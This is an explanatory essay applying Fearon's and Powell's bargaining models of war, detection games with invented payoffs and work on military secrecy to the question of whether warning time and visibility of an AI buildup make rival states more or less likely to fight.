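# Warning Time, Visible Buildup and the Risk of War Between AI-Armed Rivals

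## Why would warning time or visibility decide whether rivals bargain or fight?

A state can learn what it may soon face by watching a rival build a fleet, develop a new class of missile or mass troops near a border. How much it learns, and how early, affects what it can still do. Visibility is how likely a state is to detect a rival's buildup and judge its size and purpose correctly. Warning time is how long a state has between detecting a threat and the threat taking effect. Both are old subjects in military intelligence and arms control. They matter again because states now compete over advanced AI, which could change who would win a war and leaves fewer visible traces than ships or missile silos.

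Strategic warning is notice that a rival is building a capability or preparing for war, such as satellite photographs of a half-built missile field. It usually arrives months or years ahead. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or under way, such as a radar track of incoming missiles, and it usually arrives minutes to days ahead.

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. A government considering prevention may have years to decide, while one considering preemption may have only hours. The preventive motive comes from a power shift, meaning a change in each side's chance of winning a war.

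According to the theory of war, more visibility and longer warning don't always favor peace, even though surprises are dangerous and time allows for talks. Their effect depends on what would make the two sides fight.

### War as a failed bargain

War kills people and wastes money, and both sides know this before they start. Why don't they agree on roughly the terms the war would have produced, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed? This puzzle is the starting point for what scholars now call the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player ($50 minus $20). Both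 would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

Let p be the chance that state A wins, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and B, measured as shares of the thing in dispute. A prefers peace if it gets a share larger than p − cA, and B prefers peace if A's share stays below p + cB. Because war costs both sides something, there is always a gap between these figures, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. This result assumes that there is a true chance of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling on defeat, and that the states can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon allowed that some prizes, such as a throne, may be hard to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that a bargain exists even then, because the two sides could draw lots at the same odds as the war and skip the fighting.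 They don't because the loser of the draw could fight anyway.

Rational states can still miss a bargain that exists. One reason is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Much milder ignorance can also prevent a bargain. Suppose A knows that the odds are even but not whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. If the cost is $20, B will accept $30. If it is $5, B will hold out for $45. A can offer $45, which B will accept in either case, and keep $55. Or it can offer $30, which leaves A with $70 if B accepts and a war worth $30 to A if B refuses. If A thinks the chance of the higher cost is above 62.5 percent, the low offer has the better expected return, and A knowingly risks war by making it.

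Better visibility addresses this problem directly, because if A could see B's true position, it would offer exactly enough for B to accept. Talk alone cannot reveal that position, since B has reason to claim that war would do it little harm whether or not that is true. A state with hidden strength may also have good reason to keep it hidden. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan would probably have accepted a compromise, but it could not correct the Russian mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have given the plan away.

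It is less clear than the model suggests how often ignorance of a rival's strength causes wars. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders facing a tough stand in a crisis and concluding that their adversary must be militarily stronger than they had thought. Leaders do, however, often revise their view of how willing an adversary is to fight.

Better information does not always lead to a deal. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly to find out. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they had less doubt and became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Britain had learned that it would rather fight Hitler than satisfy him. If all wars came from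 private information, learning more about an adversary should have made a settlement easier to find.

### When the rival will be stronger later

That kind of war needs another explanation, and the main candidate is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit its future strength. A rising state that wants to avoid war while it is still weak can promise moderation. But once it has grown, it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to the promise. Its rival can foresee this. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after the shift, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

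Fearon reads part of July 1914 this way. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what Russia would later do with it in the Balkans. Russia might have gained from promising restraint there if anyone could have enforced the promise, but nobody could, so such a deal was hardly worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

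In this argument, both states see the shift in power coming and agree about its size, and Fearon observes that they go to war partly because they agree. This is the subject's central difficulty, because the same visibility that would prevent a war of miscalculation can give a state a reason to start a preventive one.

How large must the shift be? Powell gives a general condition. Two states share a stream of benefits, year after year, and each can go to war at any time to lock in what it expects to win. For peace to hold this year, the declining state must get at least as much from peace as from attacking now. The most that peace can give it is all of this year's benefits, plus whatever it can count on from next year onward. So it attacks if

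war value today > all of this year's benefits + discount factor × what it can count on from next year.

The discount factor is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit today. The last term needs more care because it depends on how the two states bargain. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands each year, and the declining state can only give in or fight. The rising state therefore leaves it just enough that it gains nothing by fighting, which is the declining state's war value at that time. The calculation starts with that assumption because it makes the arithmetic easy.

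Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 in total over all years, and the discount factor is 0.9. One year's use is then worth 0.1, because 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. War would do 0.2 worth of damage to the declining state, whose chance of winning is 0.7 this year and 0.3 from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If it waits, war will be worth only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to it next year, so its rival will leave it only that much. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's benefits, peace is worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to the declining state, so it attacks now.

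Even if the rising state sincerely wants peace, it cannot concede enough this year to prevent an attack, and the declining state does not believe its promises about later years. Raising the cost of war helps surprisingly little. In this example, attacking remains the declining state's better choice at any war cost below 0.6, three times the assumed figure, because a costlier war also weakens its position in next year's bargaining.

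If the same decline is spread over eight yearly steps of 0.05, attacking today is still worth 0.5. But war next year will be worth 0.45, so peace can give the declining state as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. That is slightly more than attacking is worth, and the margin grows in later years, so the declining state need not attack. With seven equal steps, the first drop would be too large for peace to match the value of attacking. To keep the peace over the eight steps, the rising state must give up 95 percent of the benefits in the first year, 90 percent in the second and so on down to 60 percent in the eighth. After that, 10 percent a year is enough.

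The declining state loses the same total amount of power in both versions, but the versions differ in how much it loses in a single year relative to what the two states have to divide that year. From its starting position, this state can tolerate a drop of at most about 5.6 percentage points in a year.

These results assume that the rising state will demand as much as it can. Powell's own condition leaves more room for peace because it counts everything that the rising state could credibly promise. A promise is credible as long as it leaves the rising state no worse off than war would. After the jump, the rising state's war value is 0.7 minus its own cost of war, c. The rest could in principle go to the declining state, so peace could give the declining state as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + c), or 0.37 + 0.9c. The single jump then makes war unavoidable only if c is below about 0.14. If war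 would also cost the rising state 0.2, peace could give the declining state 0.55, which is enough for a bargain.

The example therefore proves that a jump from 0.7 to 0.3 will end in war if the stronger party takes all the gains from peace once it is stronger, but not that war is inevitable otherwise. States that have just gained a large advantage tend to drive hard bargains, and a declining state would be rash to count on anything else, but this is a judgment about behavior, not a mathematical result.

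For very patient states, Powell's condition reduces to a rule of thumb. The declining state attacks if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the benefits that would survive a war, is larger than the fraction the war would destroy. With a 40-point shift, it attacks if war would destroy less than about 29 percent of what is at stake. A nuclear exchange would destroy far more than that, so by this rule a preventive war that risked one would rarely make sense.

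An eight-year decline counts as slow in the example because the states care a good deal more about the present than about the future. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead, a year's benefits are worth only 0.01. On Fearon's assumption, peace in the first year of the eight-step decline then offers 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.456, and the declining state attacks. To prevent that attack, the same decline would have to take eighty years. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied shifts that play out over any number of periods and similarly found that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay. Gradual change is therefore safer than a jump of the same size, but it can still lead to war.

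Powell also describes disputes over a prize that is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. Here too, the danger depends on how much power shifts at once. In Fearon's 1996 model, the states never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side keeps preferring to give it. War becomes possible when a particular concession makes the chance of victory jump, though Powell found that the jump must be large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits.

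### A slow shift is different from early notice of a fast one

A long warning can precede a sudden change as well as a gradual one, and the arithmetic for the two cases looks quite different. A state may learn five years ahead that its rival will bring a decisive weapon into service on a certain date, with little changing until then. People who argue for more warning time often have the eight-step case in mind instead, in which a rival grows gradually and in plain view while diplomats adjust the terms.

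Suppose the numbers are the same, except that the chance of winning stays at 0.7 for five years before it drops to 0.3. In each of the first four years, the declining state knows that it can still attack next year on equally good terms. Peace can therefore give it up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for war, so it can wait. In the fifth year it faces the original choice between 0.5 from war and 0.19 from peace.

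| Situation | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from 0.7 to 0.3 next year | 0.5 | 0.19 | Attack |
| Eight yearly drops of 0.05, first year | 0.5 | 0.505 | Peace possible |
| One drop, five years' notice, years one to four | 0.5 | 0.55 | Wait |
| One drop, five years' notice, year five | 0.5 | 0.19 | Attack |

*The declining state's choice, on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes the demands.*

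If nothing can alter the jump in power, early notice only lengthens the time in which to attack. With five years of notice, the rivals stay at peace for four years and then fight the same war. In practice the result could be worse, because a government that is unsure of the date has reason to strike early rather than risk waiting until the final year, and years of preparation may make its attack more effective.

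Warning helps when someone can use the time to reduce the coming shift in power. The declining state might catch up by building the same capability, or protect itself, for example by hardening its forces so that the rival's new weapon gives less of an advantage. In the example, anything that keeps the declining state's chance of winning next year at about 0.644 or higher removes its reason to attack, even if its rival still gains some ground.

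The threatened state might also offer concessions in exchange for a halt to the buildup. Fearon had noted that a rising state can have an incentive to limit or give away the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011) formalized this idea in *Bargaining over power*, with a model in which two states bargain over both the prize and the resources that decide who would win a war. War then never occurs, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up some of its future strength now, so its rival doesn't have to trust a promise about how it will behave later. The Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern, because the two sides negotiated over the Soviet missiles themselves, which would have strengthened Moscow's position as soon as they became operational.

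This is a strong objection to the pessimistic reading of Powell, because anyone who predicts a preventive war must explain why the rising state did not trade away part of its growing power. Chadefaux offers several reasons why such a trade might fail or not be worth making, including third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of converting one kind of power into another. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against the others. The basic model also assumes that the instruments of power, such as cannons, have no other use. Chadefaux later relaxes this assumption, which fits AI badly. A data center that could train a military system can also serve paying customers, so a state that shuts it down loses income as well as power.

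A negotiated halt also depends on warning. It requires verification, meaning that the parties use inspections, sensors or data to check that each side is keeping the agreement. It also depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to get from its present position to a usable forbidden or decisive capability. If breakout takes two years and inspectors would notice within a month, the other side has almost two years to respond. If breakout takes three weeks, a state could finish before inspectors noticed, so the halt would protect hardly anyone.

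Early notice of a buildup may also let a state threaten its rival before the buildup has gone far. Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this possibility. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher summarizes their model as showing that rivals can deter a fully observable buildup in advance.

Too little tactical warning also creates pressure to strike first. By Powell's reasoning, a preemptive attack follows the same logic as a preventive one. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, and if striking first brings a large advantage, holding back amounts to a sudden power shift in the rival's favor. The size of that advantage depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology of the time.

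Short warning times are expensive even if no attack comes, because forces must always be ready. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower seems to have weighed a similar problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, he feared that American forces would need to be ready at every moment to do the enemy more damage than it could hope to do in return. Measures that lengthen tactical warning could therefore also weaken the motive for preventive war by making it cheaper to live with a dangerous rival.

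All the figures in these examples are forecasts. A state acts on the shift in power it expects, which may differ greatly from the one that occurs. This makes the theory hard to test because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, a statistical study needs a measure of what leaders expected, and records of observed power do not supply one. Visibility also matters because it affects what a state expects. A government with a poor view of its rival may mistake a slow climb for a jump and attack to prevent something that was never going to happen. A clear view would have prevented that war, but if the jump had been real, a clear view would have confirmed the case for attacking.

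### Why AI raises the question now

An AI system might change the likely outcome of a war within months if it found flaws in a rival's military networks faster than the rival could repair them, or if it greatly sped up weapons research. Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. It is uncertain whether AI will shift power this fast, but if it does, the single jump describes the situation better than the eight steps.

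Much of the progress in AI also comes from software, such as better training methods, which photographs cannot show. Outsiders can observe at least part of a country's compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. But a state could watch a rival build a data center for two years and still have almost no warning of what the AI developed there will be able to do. Distinguishability, which is how well outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one, or an offensive use from a defensive one, is also low. A building full of chips looks much the same whichever work it does.

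These features also make it harder to negotiate a halt in AI than it was to negotiate the removal of missiles from Cuba. A government can remove missiles in view of its rivals, but its engineers cannot unlearn what they know. A halt in AI would therefore probably have to restrict compute, which rivals can at least partly see, rather than ideas. The more a state could do with better ideas on the same chips, the less warning such a halt would preserve.

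*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the theories of Fearon and Powell to conflict between AI-armed actors. It covers AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether humans use it as a tool or it acts for itself. Clifton considers failures of commitment and incomplete information the most plausible reasons why such actors, if rational, would fight. The agenda also asks whether capabilities are likely to jump or grow gradually, but leaves the question open. It suggests that AI could upset the older theory because machines may be able to make credible commitments, and to model one another, in ways that governments cannot. If a rising power could reliably commit to how it would act later, a large power shift would no longer be a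 reason for war.

Clifton is openly unsure about the effect of transparency. A country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, meant to make a terrible threat believable, while there is still time to object. But closer monitoring also makes such a device more valuable to the country that builds it, because the rival is more likely to see it. In a game of Chicken, similarly, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver sees it happen.

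## What happens when a buildup can be hidden?

In the examples so far, the shift in power was coming whatever either state did, and both knew it. A weapons program is different because a government chooses to start it. The government may never begin if it expects its rival to notice and attack, but it may try if it thinks it can finish unnoticed. That possibility gives the rival a reason to attack even without evidence of a program.

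*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a buildup that can be hidden. It argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chose to make, not from economic growth. An earlier abstract by Monteiro, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, says that when a shift comes from such an investment, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the state is making it. This makes the commitment problem less important and private information important again, though the hidden information is now about a state's action rather than a trait.

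### Arming, detection and attack

The model has a target, which may arm, and a rival, which may attack to stop it. They move in this order:

1. The target decides whether to pay for new arms, which will be ready only in the next period.
2. The rival looks for evidence. If the target is arming, the rival finds evidence with some probability. If the target is not arming, the rival never finds any.
3. The rival either attacks or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. The target can accept the offer or fight.
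4. In the next period, a target that armed and escaped attack is stronger, so the rival has to offer it more.

Evidence of arming is therefore conclusive, while a lack of evidence is not.

If arming costs more than it would gain, the target leaves it alone. If arming pays but a preventive war would cost the rival more than the power shift would, the target arms and the rival puts up with it. War is possible only when arming would pay and stopping it would pay too. What happens then depends on the quality of the evidence. In the proofs that Debs and Monteiro published online, the target stays unarmed if

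(1 − chance of detection) × gain from arming ≤ cost of arming.

When detection is certain, the left side is zero. The target would waste its money by arming, so it doesn't. The rival then has no buildup to attack, and peace holds.

When detection is too unlikely for this condition to hold, neither state can follow a fixed policy. If the target never armed, the rival would never strike without evidence, so the target would do better by arming. But if the target always armed, the rival would always strike, and arming would be pointless. In the only stable outcome, the target arms with some probability and the rival, seeing no evidence, strikes with some probability. These probabilities are better read as each government's uncertainty about what the other has decided than as governments choosing at random.

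### A detection game with numbers

The following game is simpler than Debs and Monteiro's, and its numbers are invented. The target loses 10 by arming and gains 40 if its program succeeds. It loses 50 if the rival strikes, whether or not it was arming. The rival loses 20 if it strikes and 60 if the program succeeds. A strike always stops the program. The rival detects arming with probability d and has no false alarms. When it detects arming, it strikes, since 20 is less than 60.

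The harder decision comes when it detects nothing. Let s be the chance that it strikes anyway. A target that does not arm can expect −50s. A target that arms can expect

−10 − 50d + (1 − d) × [40(1 − s) − 50s].

The target is indifferent between the two when s = (30 − 90d) / (40 − 90d).

Let a be the chance that the target arms. A rival that has seen nothing should put the chance of a hidden program at a(1 − d) / (1 − ad). Its expected loss is 60 times that chance if it holds back and 20 if it strikes, so it is indifferent when the chance is one in three. Setting the expression equal to one third gives a = 1 / (3 − 2d).

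With a detection chance of 10 percent, s is 21/31, or about 68 percent, and a is about 36 percent. The total chance of war is ad + (1 − ad)s, or about 69 percent. Most of these wars are mistakes, because 63 percent of the strikes hit a state that was not arming.

| Cost of a strike | Chance of detection | Target arms | Rival strikes after seeing nothing | Chance of war | Share of strikes on a state not arming |
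|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 36% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| 20 | 30% | 42% | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no strikes |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 68% | 68% | 81% |

*Results of the illustrative game. All payoffs are invented.*

War becomes rarer as detection improves, and it disappears once the chance of detection passes one in three. At 40 percent, a target that armed could expect a payoff of −10 − 20 + 24 = −6 even if the rival never struck on suspicion, so it doesn't arm. Debs and Monteiro prove more generally that better evidence narrows the conditions under which war can happen, makes war less likely under those conditions, and reduces the share of wars that are mistakes.

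Before surveillance reaches that threshold, though, improving it leads the target to arm more often, 42 percent of the time instead of 36. A rival with better surveillance is more reassured when it sees nothing, so the target can try to arm more often before the rival becomes suspicious enough to strike. The risk of war still halves, so a government that judged its surveillance by how many rivals tried to arm would be wrong to conclude that the first improvements had made war more likely.

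In the last row of the table, halving the cost of a strike leaves the chance of war almost unchanged, but four in five strikes now hit a state that was not arming. At the lower cost, the rival will strike when it puts the chance of a hidden program at only one in six, and the target responds by arming less. The rival still has to strike on suspicion just as often, because that frequency depends on how tempted the target is to arm, not on the cost of the strike. This is Debs and Monteiro's result that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against a country that isn't arming. They illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

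How much visibility is enough to prevent arming depends heavily on how much the target fears the war itself. The one-in-three threshold is low here because the target loses 50 if attacked. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival never offers the target more in peace than the target could get by fighting, so a target that gets caught loses only its investment and the gain it hoped for. With an investment of 10 and a gain of 40, the chance of detection in that model would have to be 75 percent to prevent arming.

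### False alarms

Real intelligence also produces evidence of programs that do not exist. For example, a pharmaceutical plant can look like a weapons laboratory. The assumption that evidence is conclusive excludes such mistakes.

In the peaceful case, where the detection chance is 40 percent, complete peace is no longer stable if a target that is not arming also has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm. If the target never armed, the rival would know that every alarm was false and would ignore them all, so the target could arm safely.

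The rival is now indifferent between striking and not striking after an alarm when one alarm in three is real. If a is the probability that the target arms, this means 0.4a / [0.4a + 0.05(1 − a)] = 1/3, so the target arms about 6 percent of the time. To keep the target from arming more often, the rival must strike after about nine alarms in ten. War comes about 6 percent of the time, and two strikes in three respond to false alarms.

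With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, war occurs about 49 percent of the time. An alarm is then such weak evidence that the threat of a strike in response no longer deters the target, and the rival again sometimes strikes without an alarm. Even if the rival detected every program, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would leave the chance of war at about 2.5 percent, compared with zero if the evidence were conclusive.

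These figures assume that the rival knows how unreliable its alarms are. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often overstate the precision of their information, especially when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in the estimates or when leaders have no combat experience. Schub also argues that certainty makes peace more likely when the evidence warrants it but can make war more likely when it doesn't. In the game with 5 percent false alarms, a rival that thought its alarms infallible would strike at every alarm. The target would then never arm, so every strike would be a mistake.

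### Why states hide what they have

It isn't always hard for a state to prove that it is not arming, or for a strong state to show its strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, observes that soldiers and leaders have historically found many credible ways to reveal their capabilities without much sacrifice. Secrecy is therefore often a choice, and since hiding is so dangerous, that choice needs an explanation.

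Arming can itself give states a reason for secrecy. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that start with no private information. Each invests in military capacity before they bargain, and if the bargaining fails, what they have built determines how the war goes. In a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about how much they have built, even though this creates a risk of war. The reasoning is similar to that in the detection game. If a rival were sure that a state had armed heavily and would make concessions accordingly, the state could save the money and collect the concessions anyway. If the rival were sure that it had not armed, the state would gain from a secret buildup. The states therefore create the private information that Fearon's theory took as given. Meirowitz and Sartori think this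 explains why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

A strong state may also want to look weak. During a crisis, it wants its rival to know it is strong so that it can get a better deal. If war comes anyway, it would prefer that the rival had underestimated it and not prepared. Slantchev (2010) models this dilemma in *Feigning Weakness*. A state that is either strong or weak makes a demand, and its opponent either accepts or goes to war. If the opponent chooses war, it can pay to mobilize extra forces, which is worth the money only against a strong state.

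In the equilibria Slantchev focuses on, the weak state makes a modest demand. The strong state sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength and carries a higher risk of war, and sometimes feigns weakness by making the modest one. If it feigns weakness too often, the opponent will respond to modest demands by mobilizing. Suppose the opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and will mobilize if, after seeing the demand, it puts the chance that the state is strong above 20 percent. The strong state can then feign weakness up to a quarter of the time. At that rate, one in five modest demands comes from a strong state, which is just low enough to keep the opponent from mobilizing.

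Slantchev finds fewer feints where surprise does more damage. An opponent with more to lose from being unprepared will mobilize on slighter suspicion, which leaves less opportunity to deceive it.

Slantchev's case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American leaders deciding whether to push on and unify Korea looked for the preparations China would need for a serious war. They saw no large troop movements across the Yalu River, no mobilization of the economy and no air-raid precautions in Beijing. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, but China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched over mountain roads and hidden by day, and any who had to move in daylight had orders to freeze when aircraft appeared. General MacArthur's offensive of November 24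 ran into them and collapsed.

Slantchev thinks China's real aim was to stop the Americans short of the border. An open deployment might have done that, but it would also have exposed the army to American air power if the warning failed. Scholars still dispute why Washington misjudged the danger, and some think Chinese leaders wanted the fight. But if Slantchev is right, a lack of visible preparation is poor evidence that a state is weak or unwilling to fight, because the states with the most reason to correct a rival's underestimate may be the ones that hide their strength.

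Weak states have their own reasons to preserve doubt about whether they are armed. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) consider a small power that starts without advanced weapons and does not know a big power's intentions. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks if it finds the small power unarmed but not if it finds it armed.

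If the small power cannot hide its weapons, it always tries to acquire them when they are cheap enough to be worth having, because weapons that the opportunist can see will keep it away. If the big power cannot tell whether the weapons exist, owning them in secret deters no more attacks than not owning them, and they help only once the fighting has begun. The small power then has less to gain from them, so it invests less often unless they are very cheap. Even without weapons, it gets some deterrence from the big power's doubt, at a lower cost than acquiring them.

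An armed small power may keep quiet about its weapons too, because displaying them could lead the big power to think it would share them with terrorists. When weapons are expensive enough, Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big power prefers not to know whether the small power is armed, because this ignorance keeps the small power from arming. When weapons are cheaper, some opportunists would rather know. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a small power that they would have left alone had they known it was armed.

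Even perfect inspections can invite an attack by revealing that a country is unarmed, so this problem is a more serious challenge to visibility than false alarms are. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival fears a future threat and has no reason to attack a state it knows is unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the rival is an opportunist and attacks such a state. A country often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, or therefore whether proving its weakness would prevent an attack or invite one.

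A nation may face one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack it if it were growing stronger. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this situation and derives conditions under which the nation does best to stay ambiguous toward both. Those conditions depend on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

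Some capabilities, such as a way to exploit a flaw in a rival's software, work only while they stay secret, because the rival can repair the flaw once it learns of it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study how states handle such capabilities during a long peacetime competition. They point out that a state gets no political benefit from a capability it hides, because its adversaries don't know the real balance of power and so aren't impressed by it. But revealing the capability invites countermeasures. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it, and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

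If that is how states choose, the capabilities they show are a biased sample of the ones they have. A rival will tend to see the capabilities that remain useful once exposed and miss those that a single countermeasure would defeat. Gathering more intelligence about what a state displays does little to correct this bias.

### How close is the program to success?

In the detection game, arming is a single step, but large programs take years. A rival may know that a program exists but not how far along it is, and must decide when to stop waiting.

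Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modeled a nuclear program that a rival watches imperfectly over time. Unless the two states make a deal, the rival waits and attacks only when the program seems about to succeed. In the version in their online appendix, the program has two stages, and in each period the rival may or may not learn the program's current stage. If the rival learns that the program is in the last stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the program is still in the first stage, it puts the chance of the last stage at zero. It may usually learn nothing, and then it has to estimate the stage from the time that has passed.

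A hypothetical example shows how that estimate changes. Suppose a program in its first stage has a 20 percent chance each year of advancing to its last stage. Starting in the year it advances, it has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a weapon, which the rival would learn of immediately. After one year without news, the chance that the program has reached its last stage is about 18 percent. It rises to 32 percent after two years, 43 percent after three and 52 percent after four. A rival willing to attack at 50 percent will therefore attack in the fourth year, even though it has discovered nothing new. There is still a 48 percent chance that the program is in its first stage.

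In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, the rival doesn't know whether a program exists, so seeing nothing makes it less suspicious by suggesting that there isn't one. Here, the rival already knows that the program exists, so each further year of seeing nothing makes it more worried about how far the program has come.

The estimate may never rise high enough to cause an attack if a program is slow to reach its last stage but quick to finish once there. For example, if the chance of reaching the last stage is 10 percent a year and the chance of then finishing is 30 percent a year, the estimate never rises above about 26 percent. A program that had reached the last stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, so the lack of a weapon suggests that it hasn't. A rival that needed to be half sure would wait indefinitely, and the weapon would probably take it by surprise.

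Bas and Coe report that a nuclear program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the character and outcome of most encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also warn that better monitoring and efforts to delay programs may encourage states to pursue nuclear weapons. A plausible reason is that a rival that expects to detect the final step toward a bomb has less need to attack, or threaten to attack, when the program begins. The state can then start a program it would otherwise have judged too dangerous.

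In later work, Bas and Coe found that the two sides can make a deal only if costly conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the program is near success. A late deal must be more generous to the state that gives up its program, so a state that expects the rival to offer one will refuse an early deal and keep working until it gets the better terms.

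Secrecy makes any such deal harder. Chadefaux's solution to the commitment problem was for a rising state to trade away some of its future strength, but a state that can arm in secret might take the payment and arm anyway. Debs and Monteiro find that when their model continues indefinitely, the rival must pay the target enough to make secret arming unattractive. The larger the payment, the more attractive a preventive war becomes, since war would disarm the target without payment. They show that a bargain can be impossible even if both states care almost as much about the future as about the present.

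### When does visibility keep the peace?

The invented game ended in peace when the chance of detection was 40 percent. That result depended on a rival that would really have struck, a target that was free not to arm, and evidence that came in time. Visibility has a different effect when these assumptions change.

If striking meant a loss of 70 for the rival instead of 20, it would be worse than the loss of 60 that it would prevent. The rival would let the target arm in full view. The states would stay at peace, but power would shift, and seeing the buildup would not have helped the rival. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result when war delays the target only briefly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-time loss of 1 from a preventive war is equivalent to losing about 0.37 a year if the war sets the target back by two years, but only about 0.15 a year if it sets it back by ten. A war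 that the rival could easily win may therefore not be worth fighting if it would destroy the target's buildings but not its knowledge.

Having more ways to strike can also weaken deterrence. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) adds an option between war and acceptance called hassling, meaning limited attacks that slow a program down, such as Israel's cyberattack and airstrike on a Syrian reactor in 2007. These attacks can be useful once a program exists. But if a state is known to be good at them, its rivals may be bolder because they expect a limited attack rather than a war. In the detection game, if the target expected detection to bring only a limited strike, with a loss of 5 instead of 50, the detection chance needed to stop it from arming would double from one in three to two in three.

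Threats cannot deter a buildup that nobody decided on for military reasons. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a country's economic growth will make its rival lose 60 in power, and that the rival would lose 20 by striking to prevent this. A rival that cannot see whether the growth is happening expects to lose 15, so it does not strike. A rival that can see the growth strikes whenever it happens, which raises the chance of war from zero to 25 percent. If the chance of such growth were 50 percent, a rival that could not see it would expect to lose 30 and would always strike, while one that could see it would strike only half the time. Visibility therefore lets the rival strike only when the shift is happening, which makes war more likely if the rival would otherwise have held back and less likely if it would otherwise have struck.

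Some buildups fall in between, such as a data center that covers its costs by serving paying customers. Building it is a choice, but its owner would have reasons to build it even without a military use. Under Debs and Monteiro's condition, if arming costs nothing, only certain detection will prevent it. The detection game is less strict because the target also fears the attack itself. When the cost of arming falls to zero in that game, the chance of detection needed to prevent it rises from 33 percent to 44 percent. The owner would also lose the commercial income if the data center were destroyed. Neither calculation includes this loss, which would make a threat more effective.

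A rival that discovers a buildup only after the arms are ready can no longer threaten to stop it. Peace therefore depends on the chance of detection in time, which may be far lower than the chance of eventual detection. Suppose a rival eventually discovers 80 percent of hidden programs, but only a quarter of those discoveries come early enough for a strike. The effective detection chance is then 20 percent, and war occurs about 58 percent of the time. If half of the discoveries came early enough, the effective chance would be 40 percent and there would be no war, even though the rival would still discover 80 percent of programs overall.

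## Why does short warning of an attack tempt both sides to strike first?

A state may watch a rival arm for years and still learn of an attack only hours or minutes before it comes. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, an army can almost never hide a major deployment completely, but it can often conceal its final preparations. Even three hours' notice leaves political leaders little time to make and carry out a new decision, so they must largely decide in advance how sure of an attack they need to be before they respond.

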